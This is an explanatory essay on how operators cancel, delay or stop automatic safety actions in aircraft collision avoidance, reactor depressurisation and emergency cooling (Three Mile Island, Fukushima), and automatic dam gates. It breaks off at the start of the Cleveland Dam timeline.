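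*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the designers ranked three principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and they would soon do so if it interfered with their flying, losing its protection.

To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers called the resulting interval the "nuisance budget". It begins when pilots would no longer find an automatic pull-up a nuisance and ends when the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move together as the aircraft approaches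 that point, so an alert pilot can see the automatic pull-up coming and pull up first.

How early an automatic pull-up must begin depends on how hard the aircraft can pull. If an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second with its wings level, a 5 g pull-up at constant speed loses about 130 metres of height before the descent stops, and a 2 g pull-up loses about 510 metres. Because the aircraft is losing 100 metres of height a second, the 2 g pull-up has to begin almost four seconds earlier, when a pilot is more likely to find it unnecessary.

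This matters for small private aircraft, whose autopilots generally stay below 2 g. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) proposed a way to certify Auto GCAS for these aircraft. They report that Air Force flight testers treat a dive as routine if the crew has more than 8 seconds to react before it is too late to recover, and as high risk below 2.5 seconds. Below 1.5 seconds, the testers require an automatic recovery system. Nobody has validated these thresholds statistically, and they assume an alert test crew. For an unaware or disoriented private pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for the system to take over with 4 to 10 seconds left.

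Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved since the system entered service in late 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives the same number of F-16s and adds three F-22s. Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, but some saves are hard to dispute. Popular Science describes two cases over Nevada. In one, the pilot had passed out and the system engaged at about 2,600 feet. The design goal was to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened in the past. The number of saves cannot show whether the system meets that goal, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

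There is much less evidence on nuisance activations than on saves, and Lockheed Martin gives no count of them. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, but LeClair and colleagues say some nuisance activations should be expected in military flying. They report few in their own light-aircraft trial, which had 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. That is too short to test their proposed target of one nuisance activation in 1,000 hours of cruising. Even if there had been none in 61.3 hours, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 20 hours.

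LeClair and colleagues measure the overall benefit by dividing the risk of collision when the system is in use by the risk without it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 crashes without the system. With it, 10 of those still happen because the system cannot prevent them, 5 more happen because it acts but fails, and it causes 2 new ones. The ratio is 17/100, or 0.17, so the system prevents far more crashes than it causes.

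The ratio counts all crashes equally, although the people in the last two aircraft were safe until the machine acted. The proposed limits allow the system to fail to clear terrain once in 1,000 flight hours, but to put a safe aircraft at risk only once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours en route. I would not want designers to rely on the ratio without such limits.

Pilots may also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects the system to step in might fly more aggressively, and might even use the chevrons to judge how much closer to the ground they can go.

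### From pilots to the autopilot in collision avoidance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues instructions to airline pilots to climb, descend or level off. These instructions, called resolution advisories, come 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. Pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, or 2.5 seconds if TCAS strengthens or reverses the advisory, according to IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations. The usual procedure, according to the airline association IATA, is to disengage the autopilot and follow the advisory even if it conflicts with an air traffic control instruction.

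This is human-in-the-loop control, because nothing happens unless a pilot flies the manoeuvre. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe's airspace to check how often pilots follow the order. The table shows how pilots had responded eight seconds after the order. The remaining pilots either overdid the manoeuvre or changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction.

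| Order | Cases | Followed | Weak response | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% |
| Level off, mostly from a descent | 282 | 69% | 23% | 3% |
| Level off, mostly from a climb | 342 | 62% | 32% | 2% |
| All | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% |

A stricter method gave much worse results. FlightGlobal reported that, by this method, pilots followed only 38% of first advisories correctly and went the opposite way in 33%. Most of the "opposite" cases seem to come from the method, which compares the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed target and ignores which way the aircraft was already moving. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS orders a climb at the same rate. If the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to begin and then accelerates upwards at the standard quarter of a g, the aircraft will only just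 have stopped descending eight seconds after the order. The table uses the more lenient method, which allows for this and puts opposite responses at 1%.

The lenient results are still poor, and more time would not always help. Of the 35 crews that had not responded to a climb order after eight seconds, 22 still had an active order at twelve seconds. Twenty of those had still done nothing, and two had moved the wrong way. But when TCAS told descending aircraft to level off, more than half of the crews with a weak response at eight seconds were following the order by twelve seconds. A longer window would therefore help crews who have started slowly, but probably not those who have decided against the manoeuvre or haven't understood it.

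Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Training may be part of the reason, since the *TCAS RA Survey* found that it included the rarer, more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time. Some pilots may also have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. In the few close encounters in the radar data, however, crews that ignored a climb order averaged 297 feet of vertical separation from the other aircraft, compared with 625 feet for the two crews that followed one. With only two crews in that group, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

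An obvious remedy is to link TCAS to the autopilot. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air-traffic research partnership, studied this for all types of aircraft with TCAS. Airbus had already developed such a function, which European regulators certified for the A380. The autopilot flies the advisory while the pilots supervise, and they can disconnect it. If they do nothing, the aircraft now avoids the collision. The radar results strongly support this change, though they don't measure how much better the autopilot does than pilots.

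The pilot keeps an override because a TCAS manoeuvre can be unsafe, for example if the system doesn't account for an obstacle. But the other aircraft is still a collision risk after the pilot disconnects the autopilot, so the pilot must still fly the manoeuvre unless there is a good reason not to.

### Automatic emergency descent

If an airliner loses cabin pressure at high altitude, the crew have to put on oxygen masks and descend to air they can breathe. At 40,000 feet, a person without oxygen typically has 15 to 20 seconds of useful consciousness. Some aircraft, such as the Airbus A350, can therefore start the descent automatically. The system announces the descent with a countdown, during which the crew can cancel it or take over. If they don't respond, the aircraft descends.

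A countdown makes sense here because an unnecessary descent and a missed one are both dangerous, while a short delay adds little risk. A false pressure warning could send a healthy aircraft down through other traffic, and a conscious crew can often spot the fault or choose a safer path. If the aircraft descends from 40,000 to 10,000 feet at 6,000 feet per minute, the descent takes five minutes, so a 15-second countdown adds only 5% to the time spent in thin air.

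The crew's silence can also indicate how urgent the action is. A pilot who doesn't answer a routine question may simply be busy, but a crew that doesn't respond to a cabin pressure warning may well be unconscious, which makes the descent more urgent. This reasoning doesn't apply to every countdown. When some reactors count down to releasing their steam pressure, operators who don't respond may only be dealing with something else.

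### Replacing automatic actions with manual ones

Plants sometimes replace an automatic action with a manual one, usually because equipment does not work as designed and a new procedure is cheaper than a repair. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned US reactor owners about a recent increase in such changes. Some owners were relying on operators in place of automatic systems, and others had changed the response times in their safety analyses, often without properly considering whether people could do the job.

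At the Salem Unit 2 reactor in New Jersey, the change concerned emergency cooling after a pipe break. Pumps first inject water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs dry, the plant must start recirculating the water that has escaped from the break. The NRC had approved a partly automatic switchover, in which some valves moved automatically and operators performed more than ten further actions after the tank's low-water alarm.

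In 1996 the company rewrote the emergency procedures. The new switchover gave operators less time and, in some cases, interrupted the flow of water to the reactor core. Operators were assumed to have 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break. If the switchover still took ten actions, they would have an average of about 68 seconds for each, including the time to notice the alarm and find the procedure.

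The NRC found that the company had too little evidence for the shorter time in the worst case, when a valve from the tank fails to close automatically. Operators would then have to do extra work in the same 11.3 minutes. The company had timed its crews, but its simulator could not reproduce the valve failure, so the tests left out the extra work. The company also left plausible operator mistakes out of its analysis. The change therefore needed the NRC's prior approval, which the company had not obtained.

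In another case, at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, an emergency intake pipe could not have supplied enough cooling water after an earthquake. The company planned for operators to shut off less important uses of the water. To give them time, it assumed that a canal would keep supplying water for at least an hour, although the canal was not built to withstand an earthquake. The NRC fined the company, which had started with the time its operators needed and then assumed that the plant would provide it.

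Under the guidance quoted in the notice, a manual action cannot replace automatic protection of a reactor's safety limits, although operators may still act to put the plant in a safe condition. Manual actions that replace other automatic functions should usually be temporary, until the owner repairs the automatic function. Under the industry's time-response standard, an operator may perform a safety action only if a single mistaken manipulation would not take the plant past its design requirements. The NRC let one plant add manual steps to a post-accident sampling system because a mistake there would barely affect the accident and the operators had other ways to get the information.

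In 2000 the NRC's *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* turned this judgement into a procedure. The plant's owner first calculates how much the change would add to the risk of reactor damage, including a case in which the operators always fail, and the NRC's reviewers check the result. If the added risk is low even in that case, the action needs no human-factors review. If it is high, the owner has to show in detail that crews can do the job, with evidence on staffing, training, procedures and controls. Including the case in which operators always fail is sensible because the result then doesn't rely on a guess that they fail only once in 100 attempts.

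## How can reactor operators cancel or stop a safety action?

Boiling-water reactors have an automatic depressurisation system (ADS), which opens valves to release the reactor's steam if the water level falls too far. The system first counts down for up to two minutes, during which operators can keep the valves from opening. Once a safety action has begun, operators can usually stop it only by taking a deliberate extra step, because designers want it to finish. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi show how hard it can be to know when to take that step.

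### Why a reactor releases its own steam

A boiling-water reactor makes steam at about 70 times atmospheric pressure. The fuel still gives off heat after the reactor shuts down, so water keeps boiling away and pumps have to replace it. High-pressure pumps can refill the reactor vessel at full pressure, but low-pressure pumps cannot push water in until the pressure has fallen a long way.

If a large pipe breaks, the pressure falls by itself. If a small pipe breaks and the high-pressure pumps fail, the vessel can slowly empty even with the low-pressure pumps running, because the pressure is too high for them to add water. ADS then opens relief valves that send the steam into a pool of water. This lowers the pressure so that the low-pressure pumps can refill the vessel.

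Venting also has a drawback, because the escaping steam takes water with it. Venting later keeps the fuel covered for longer but delays the water from the low-pressure pumps. The BWR Owners' Group (1982), an association of companies that own boiling-water reactors, found that these two effects tend to offset each other. Waiting until the water had fallen to the top of the fuel would change the fuel's peak temperature only slightly in most plants.

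In the typical design that the group described, ADS opens the valves only if all of these conditions hold:

- the water has fallen to a set low point, called Level 1, and a further check confirms that it is low;
- the pressure is high in the drywell, the chamber around the vessel, which suggests that a pipe has broken there;
- a timer that starts when both signals are present has run out, usually after 120 seconds;
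- at least one low-pressure pump is running.

The pump condition guards against the worst mistake, which would be to release the steam with no water ready to replace it.

If the water rises above Level 1 during the countdown, the timer resets, and it starts again from the beginning if the water falls back. Operators can also reset it by hand if they see that the level is recovering or the signals are false. If they do nothing, the valves open. This is a sensible default because an unneeded release stresses the plant but leaves the fuel supplied with water, whereas failing to release when needed can let the fuel melt.

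### Why the countdown lasts about two minutes

The timer has to run long enough for the high-pressure pumps to restore the water level, according to *TSTF Response to NRC Request for Additional Information on TSTF-592* (2023). It was written by the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry body that proposes changes to the model operating rules for US reactors. With a 20-second timer, ADS could vent the reactor when a high-pressure pump was about to bring the accident under control. Plants may set the timer to 120 seconds at most, so that the fuel doesn't overheat before the low-pressure pumps can add water. A General Electric training manual cited by the task force gives 105 seconds.

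Both limits depend on the equipment and the fuel, not on how quickly people respond. In a later General Electric design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the delay is only 29 seconds. The company explained that this allows time to start the emergency generator and pumps and open the valves, and is not meant for operators to block the release (NRC, 1992). A countdown can therefore look like time for an override even when its designers did not intend that use.

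Two minutes may be too short if the signal is confusing. Based on a lognormal curve fitted to the Oak Ridge response times for a relief valve that failed open, about 36% of crews would take more than 120 seconds to act, and about 42% would take more than 105 seconds. Operators deciding whether a water-level reading is false may be about as slow, because they also have to compare instruments, but this is a guess because the task is different.

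### Holding back the release

Pressing the reset button restarts the two-minute timer, which delays the release but does not cancel it. If the signals arrive at 12:00:00 and an operator presses reset at 12:01:30, the valves will open at 12:03:30. If the pumps lift the water above Level 1 before then, the timer resets itself and the valves stay shut. Otherwise, to keep them shut, the operator has to press the button again before 12:03:30 and then at least once every two minutes.

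This works well enough if the operators need only a little more time, but badly if they have to keep the valves shut for a long time, as they may when the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. Operators then inject a boron solution to stop the nuclear reaction. Venting by ADS protects the fuel after a pipe break, but here it could let the low-pressure pumps flood the reactor with cold water containing no boron, and the power could rise again and damage the fuel.

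To delay the release for half an hour, an operator would have to press reset at least 15 times. If, for example, the operator had a 1% chance of missing each press, the chance of missing at least one would be 14%. The BWR Owners' Group called this use of the reset "cumbersome at best" and noted that it would take up much of one operator's time during an emergency.

Plants have two ADS trip systems, each with its own timer, and either can open all the valves. This makes the valves more likely to open when needed, but operators have to hold back both systems to prevent a release. They could instead lock out every low-pressure pump, since ADS does not act unless one is running. But the plant needs some of those pumps to cool the pool that receives the steam.

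The operators' instructions also differed from the ADS settings. The emergency procedures of the time generally told operators to wait until the water fell to the top of the fuel before venting, unless at least two low-pressure systems were ready. ADS would act at Level 1, which is above the top of the fuel. Between those two levels, operators who followed the procedure might have to keep resetting ADS even though it was working as designed.

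### When ADS doesn't start by itself

ADS could also fail to start in some accidents where the reactor needed it. Valves in the main steam pipes sometimes close and cut the reactor off from the turbine and its condenser. Steam then escapes through the relief valves into the pool. It doesn't enter the drywell directly, so the drywell pressure may stay normal, in which case ADS does not start. If all the high-pressure pumps fail as well, operators have to open the relief valves themselves.

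After Three Mile Island, the NRC asked owners to change the logic so that cooling the fuel would not depend on this manual action. The BWR Owners' Group replied that operators would have at least 30 to 40 minutes. This estimate assumes that the reactor is at full power when the accident begins and that no high-pressure pumps work, and it holds even if a relief valve sticks open. Operators would have longer at lower power or with one pump partly working. The lower figure would just meet the 30-minute rule that some countries use.

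Some plants also had a partly accidental automatic backup. Low water in the reactor shut off the drywell's cooling, so the drywell warmed up and its pressure rose. Within 5 to 10 minutes the pressure would reach the ADS trigger, even with no broken pipe in the drywell. The group expected ADS to act in these plants about 10 minutes after the water fell to Level 1, unless the level had recovered.

### The eight options

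An earlier study, which the BWR Owners' Group (1981) sent to the NRC, identified two preferred changes to the logic. It did not cover how they would affect the new emergency procedures or accidents in which the control rods fail, so the 1982 study compared eight options, including leaving the design alone.

| Option | High drywell pressure | Water level that triggers ADS | Manual inhibit switch |
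|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (existing design) | Required | Level 1 | No |
| 2 | Not required | Level 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Not required | Top of the fuel | No |
| 4 | Not required after about 8 minutes of low water | Level 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Not required after about 8 minutes of low water | Top of the fuel | No |
| 6 | Required, unless the pool is hot | Level 1 | Yes |
| 7 | Required, unless the pool is hot | Top of the fuel | No |
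| 8 | Required | Level 1 | Yes |

Dropping the pressure condition would be cheap, since it needs only a few wiring changes. But ADS would then act two minutes after any fall to Level 1, even if the water level was already under control. This could happen in older plants, whose smaller backup cooling systems could keep the fuel covered after the steam pipes closed but couldn't lift the water back above Level 1 within two minutes. An operator would have to stop ADS to keep it from venting the reactor. If the control rods failed, operators in several reactor designs would also have to block ADS within 10 minutes.

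Lowering the trigger to the top of the fuel would give operators more time, but many plants would need expensive new water-level instruments. It would solve only part of the problem with the reset button, because operators sometimes have to hold back ADS even when the water is below that level.

A hot pool is a good sign that the reactor is losing steam through its relief valves, so pool temperature could stand in for drywell pressure. Measuring it reliably would take many sensors, since the water does not mix evenly. The trigger temperature would have to be low enough for ADS to act within about 10 minutes if the high-pressure pumps failed, but high enough to give the water level time to recover if the control rods failed. The group was not sure that any temperature would meet both requirements.

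The bypass timer in Options 4 and 5 is simpler. It starts when the water falls to Level 1. If the water is still low after about 8 minutes, ADS stops requiring high drywell pressure and the ordinary two-minute countdown begins. If the water stays low, the valves therefore open about 10 minutes after it reached Level 1. Earlier calculations had shown that a 10-minute delay would still leave the fuel adequately cooled after the steam pipes closed, and the group presented similar results with a stuck relief valve. A pipe break inside the drywell would still raise the pressure and start the two-minute countdown straight away.

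The 8-minute setting was preliminary. Each plant would have to calculate its own, long enough for the water to recover after a control-rod failure and short enough to prevent the fuel from overheating. The group also gave older and newer plants different reset rules. In older plants, where Level 1 is about five feet above the fuel, the bypass timer would reset if the water rose above that level. In newer plants, the bypass would stay in effect once it had started, because Level 1 is only about a foot above the fuel. If the water there kept rising just above Level 1 and falling back, each new 8-minute count could leave part of the fuel uncovered again.

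The inhibit switch keeps the valves shut for long periods, so the operator doesn't have to press reset every two minutes. It needs only minor additions to the hardware. The operator still has to use the switch before the timer runs out to prevent a release.

### How strong was the reliability case?

The BWR Owners' Group also used fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of failures could cause an unwanted event, to estimate how often each option would vent the reactor unnecessarily. It concluded that the options were about equal because it expected two effects to offset each other. More automation gives faulty equipment slightly more ways to open the valves, but operators who know they alone are responsible for venting may do it too readily because they consider it the cautious choice.

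Both effects are plausible, but the study gives no probabilities for either, so it doesn't show that they are the same size. The group acknowledged that its conceptual designs made precise estimates difficult. The analysis is still a useful warning that people can also trigger a safety system by mistake, so manual control does not rule out unnecessary action.

The inhibit switch blocks ADS until operators turn it off, while a timer reset delays it by at most two minutes. A forgotten switch could therefore still be blocking ADS later in the accident, when the reactor needed venting. This difference weakens the group's argument that the switch would have a negligible effect on reliability because operators could already block ADS. The switch is probably still worth having because repeated resets are awkward, but it needs a conspicuous indicator and a procedure for when to turn it off.

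The group concluded that the new emergency procedures had already met the purpose of the NRC's request. The procedures gave operators explicit instructions for venting, and operators performed better with them in simulator exercises, although the study gives no figures. For further assurance, the group recommended adding the inhibit switch and either removing the pressure condition, bypassing it after a delay, or adding the pool-temperature signal. The timed bypass looks best on the group's evidence, because it covers the accidents that the existing logic missed without venting the older plants after two minutes or depending on a temperature setting that may not exist.

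### What plants adopted

Many owners changed the logic, and the bypass timer was among the changes, according to NRC staff comments reproduced by the Technical Specifications Task Force. Inhibit switches also became common at US boiling-water reactors. The BWR Owners' Group's conclusions did not oblige any owner to make a change. When the group submitted its first study, it told the NRC that its positions were not necessarily unanimous and that each member had to endorse them formally.

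The model specifications for one widely used design, BWR/4, limit the ADS timer to 120 seconds, a value printed in brackets because each plant supplies its own. They list 13 minutes for the bypass timer, as a maximum in one of the two trip systems and a minimum in the other. One of these is presumably a misprint, because the bypass timers do the same job in both systems, and a minimum alone would allow even an hour's delay. A 13-minute bypass followed by the two-minute countdown would open the valves 15 minutes after the water fell to Level 1. That is longer than the 10 minutes the Owners' Group had examined, so a plant would need its own calculation to justify it.

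The specifications also normally let a plant run for only eight days with a broken timer, or four if certain high-pressure cooling equipment is also out of service. The task force originally proposed 30 days for a broken bypass timer, partly because no accident analysis relied on it and operators could still vent the reactor by hand. After the NRC staff questioned this, the task force realised that its proposal also allowed 30 days for broken manual controls. A plant could have run for a month with neither the bypass timers nor the manual controls working, leaving no way to start ADS in an accident that left the drywell pressure normal. In its 2023 revision, the task force went back to eight days for the bypass timers.

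### Once the action has begun

Operators get no countdown before an automatic reactor shutdown and cannot cancel it. They can prevent it only by correcting the problem in time, and they rarely have long. If a boiling-water reactor at full power loses its normal water supply, the falling water level triggers a shutdown after about 7 to 15 seconds. The BWR Owners' Group considered a signal that would shut the reactor down as soon as the feedwater pumps stopped. It expected the change to cut demands on the relief valves by less than 1%, and noted that operators would lose the chance to restart the pumps and avoid the shutdown.

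US design rules require a protective action to complete its intended sequence once it starts, whether it was started automatically or by a person. The requirement comes from IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The action must not stop merely because the signal that started it has disappeared, but designers may provide for deliberate intervention to stop it. Once the sequence is complete, the system may return to normal only after a deliberate action by an operator.

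The signal that triggers a safety action often disappears because the action is working. Suppose emergency pumps ran only while the pressure was below a limit. They would raise the pressure and switch off, the leak would lower it again, and the pumps would restart. Repeated starts could damage the motors, and the reactor would get less water than it needs. Stopping an action halfway can also be worse than finishing it or never starting it. If ADS closed its valves midway through a release, the vessel would already have lost water, but its pressure might still be too high for the low-pressure pumps to refill it.

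Engineers usually prevent this by "sealing in" the signal. In a simple relay circuit, the signal energises a coil, which closes a contact that keeps the coil energised. The relay stays on after the original signal ends, until someone breaks the circuit with a reset button. ADS seals in the high drywell pressure signal, so it still counts if the pressure later drops, but does not seal in the low water signal during the countdown, because a rising level means the reactor may not need the release.

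In pressurised-water reactors, the corresponding emergency action is safety injection, which starts several pumps and moves many valves to send water into the reactor. In a typical Westinghouse design, operators cannot reset the signal for about the first minute. This keeps a hurried operator from interrupting the sequence before the equipment has started and the valves have reached their positions. The ADS timer, by contrast, delays the automatic action to give operators time to intervene before it starts.

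Resetting safety injection removes the signal that holds the equipment in its emergency state, but the pumps keep running until operators stop each one separately. In many Westinghouse plants, the reset also blocks another automatic start until someone recloses the breakers that shut the reactor down. This prevents a signal that is still present from restarting the pumps as soon as operators stop them. But if operators stop the pumps too early and the leak gets worse, they have to restart the pumps themselves.

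### Three Mile Island: stopping too early

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island unit 2, a pressurised-water reactor in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down within seconds. The relief valve should have closed soon afterwards, but it stuck open. A control-room light indicated only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

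High-pressure injection started automatically about two minutes into the accident, as water escaped and the pressure fell. About two and a half minutes later, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, an operator shut down one of the two pumps and cut the other's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Together, the pumps had been supplying about 1,000 gallons a minute.

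The operators were trying to keep the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, from filling completely, as they had been trained to do. Their instruments showed its water level rising. A full pressurizer is dangerous if injection has started by mistake, as the false pump start in the section on response times shows. But at Three Mile Island the reactor as a whole was losing water, and its pressure was falling while the pressurizer level rose. Water in the rest of the reactor was starting to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer.

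Nobody closed the backup valve behind the stuck one until about 2 hours and 20 minutes into the accident. By then, water no longer covered the top of the core and the fuel was badly overheating. About half of the core eventually melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on during its early stages.

A similar event had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open too, and the operators cut back the injection when the pressurizer level rose. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the fuel was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same response at full power could damage the core. He wanted clear instructions on when operators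 could stop the pumps, but the company had not sent these instructions to the plants when the Three Mile Island accident began.

The operators needed a better test for when it was safe to stop the flow, and a longer reset delay would have been a weak remedy. Blocking the controls for one minute would have made no difference, because the operators cut the flow after two and a half minutes. A ten-minute block would have kept water flowing for longer but not corrected their diagnosis, and it would have prevented operators at other plants from stopping a false start before the pressurizer filled.

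In April 1979, the NRC told operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors when they could stop high-pressure injection that had started because of low pressure. They had to leave it on until either both low-pressure pumps were delivering plenty of water and the plant had been stable for 20 minutes, or the high-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes and the reactor's water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. If the water came closer to boiling than that after they stopped the high-pressure pumps, they had to restart them.

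The temperature margin shows whether the water around the fuel is about to turn into steam, which the pressurizer level could not show. At Three Mile Island the water reached its boiling point within about six minutes of the start of the accident. The operators would have failed the test when they cut the flow and throughout the time the leak was draining the reactor. The NRC soon qualified the 20-minute requirement, because injecting cold water at high pressure for a long time can strain the reactor vessel.

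Later procedures for Westinghouse reactors replaced the fixed time with a combination of measurements. Operators may stop the injection if the water is far enough below boiling, the steam generators can remove heat, the pressure is stable or rising, and the pressurizer holds enough water. They then watch for signs that they need to restart it. A single misleading reading can't justify stopping the pumps, but the crew has to assess all four conditions correctly during an emergency.

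### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1: stopping an action that could not be resumed

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was an old boiling-water reactor with two isolation condensers. In each condenser, steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of cool water, condenses, and runs back into the reactor by gravity. The condensers need no pumps, so they can work without the plant's main electricity supply as long as their valves are open.

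An earthquake shut the reactor down at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and both condensers started automatically at 14:52. The reactor's pressure then fell by about a third in eleven minutes, which for boiling water at those pressures corresponds to a temperature drop of more than 25°C. The plant's rules limited cooling to 55°C an hour to protect the reactor vessel from thermal stress, and the operators stopped both condensers at about 15:03.

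They then used only one condenser, opening and closing one of its valves several times to keep the pressure in its normal range. They last closed it at about 15:34. The tsunami flooded the plant a few minutes later, and unit 1 lost its main electricity and then its battery power. The condenser was off, and the operators could no longer open the valve or see its position from the control room.

TEPCO, the plant's owner, gave the cooling limit as the reason for stopping the condensers. Operators told the Japanese parliament's investigation commission that they also wanted to check whether a leak was causing the pressure to fall. Both reasons make sense for a reactor that still had power and could start cooling again within seconds. The operators could not have known at 15:34 that they would lose that ability three minutes later.

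The condensers had a circuit that detected broken pipes and closed the valves to keep radioactive steam from escaping. When the circuit lost its battery power, it produced the same signal to close the valves as a real break would. This spurious actuation came from a design that treated closed valves as the safe state, which is correct if a pipe has broken but not if the condenser is the reactor's only remaining source of cooling.

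When some indicator lights came back in the early evening, the operators saw that valves were closed. They opened them at 18:18 and saw a little steam outside, which suggested that the condenser was working. The steam soon stopped. Worried that the condenser's tank had run out of water, they closed a valve at 18:25 and did not reopen it until about 21:30. For much of this time, the managers in the plant's emergency centre believed that the condenser was still running, so they did not treat unit 1 as the most urgent case. TEPCO's later calculations suggest that fuel damage began before 19:00.

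The Three Mile Island criteria would not have dealt with this problem, because they test whether a reactor can do without cooling when operators turn it off, and at 15:34 unit 1 could. The operators also needed to know whether they would be able to turn the cooling back on. The earthquake had already cut off outside power, so there was a case for leaving one condenser running. This would have put some extra stress on the vessel, but a single fast cooldown does far less harm than a melted core.

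An open valve might not have saved the reactor. The false break signal could have closed it again, depending on which power supplies failed first and how far each valve moved before it lost power, which investigators could not fully reconstruct. The operators would also have needed to know that refilling the condenser's tank was their most important job, and to do it within hours in a flooded plant.

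## How much time is there to stop or correct an automatic dam gate?

Operators may have only a few minutes to stop a gate that opens by mistake and endangers people in the river below, but several hours to open one that has stayed shut in a flood and endangers the dam itself. At Cleveland Dam in British Columbia, two people died in 2020 after a gate opened unexpectedly, and staff began to close it about half an hour after it started to move. At Braskereidfoss in Norway in 2023, operators had more than three hours to open the floodgates but did not notice that they needed to.

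### How automatic gate control works

A controller moves an automatic gate to keep the reservoir at the level the owner wants, called the setpoint. It opens the gate a little when a sensor shows that the water is above the setpoint and closes it when the water is too low. Most controllers ignore very small differences, so that waves don't keep the gate moving, and limit how far the gate travels in one step. They also have to wait for each movement to take effect before ordering the next, because a reservoir responds slowly.

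Many dams combine automatic gates with manual ones. Braskereidfoss has five gates, according to Hafslund Eco's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023), which includes findings by the consultancy DNV. One gate near the riverbed adjusts itself to keep the water level at the setpoint. Three much larger floodgates move only on an operator's command, normally from an operations centre in Lillehammer. Staff can operate the smallest gate only at the dam. A switch in each gatehouse transfers control from remote to local, mainly to protect people doing maintenance.

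How a gate fails depends on how it is built. The floodgates at Braskereidfoss hang on chains and stay where they are if their motors lose power. Chain-lifted gates therefore tend to fail shut, which is dangerous in a flood. Cleveland Dam has a drum gate, a hinged hollow steel structure that floats on water in a chamber beneath it. Draining the chamber lowers the drum and lets the reservoir pour over it. The gate can also sink if water leaks into the drum. *Drum gates are complex mechanical systems that must be carefully operated*, a peer-reviewed guide for dam owners, describes a gate in Wyoming that partly opened in 1986 because a painting contractor's rubbish had blocked a drain inside it. Because drum gates open when they sink, they tend to fail open, which is dangerous for people downstream.

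### The operator's clock and the public's clock

When a gate opens by mistake, the operator has until it releases enough water to do harm to stop it. People downstream have until that water reaches them to get clear. The gate's speed affects both limits, but distance downstream affects only the second.

In an invented example, a gate takes 20 minutes to open fully and raises the river by 2 metres, at a steady 10 centimetres a minute. The front of the rise travels at 3 metres a second, so it reaches bathers 1.8 kilometres downstream after 10 minutes. They notice once the water has risen 10 centimetres, can no longer wade safely after 30, and need 4 minutes to get out.

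| Minutes after the gate starts to move | At the dam | Where the bathers are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gate starts to open | Nothing has changed |
| 3 | Last chance to stop the gate | Nothing has changed |
| 9 | Last chance to sound a siren | Nothing has changed |
| 10 | The gate is half open | The river starts to rise |
| 11 | | The bathers notice |
| 13 | | Wading is no longer safe |
| 15 | | The bathers would have reached the bank |
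| 20 | The gate is fully open | The river is up 1 metre |
| 30 | | The river is up 2 metres |

Without a siren, the bathers are two minutes too late. The two deadlines, counted from when the gate starts to move, are

last moment to stop the gate = time until the rise is dangerous − time the gate takes to stop = 3 − 0 = 3 minutes

last moment to sound a siren = travel time + time until the rise is dangerous − time people need to leave = 10 + 3 − 4 = 9 minutes.

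The example assumes that the gate stops at once. If the bathers were twice as far away, they would have ten more minutes, but the operator would still have three to stop the gate, because water that has left the dam can't be brought back. A long river flattens a brief surge, so this estimate is slightly pessimistic for people far away. Closer to the dam, the siren's advantage disappears. For bathers 360 metres away, the water arrives in 2 minutes and the siren would have to sound within one minute.

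The assumed rise is realistic. When a drum gate failed at Cresta Dam in California over the July 4th weekend in 1997, the river about a mile downstream rose 13.5 feet (4.1 metres) in 40 minutes, an average of about 10 centimetres a minute. Helicopters rescued two people, and nobody was hurt.

### Cleveland Dam, 1 October 2020

Cleveland Dam holds back drinking water for the Vancouver area. The Capilano River below it runs through a steep canyon popular with hikers and anglers, and some of the best fishing is from sandbars. The dam's gate is 21 metres wide and 7 metres tall, and staff control it from a remote control room. In the wetter months, the gate moved almost continuously by itself to hold the reservoir or river steady, according to *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, a case study that the dam's owner helped review. No alarm warned the public when the gate was moving.

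On the day of the accident, maintenance workers had locked the gate out, which this report calls an inhibit. The journalist Bob Mackin obtained the owner's internal timeline through a freedom of information request.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:21 | The gate re-engages and moves past its setpoint |
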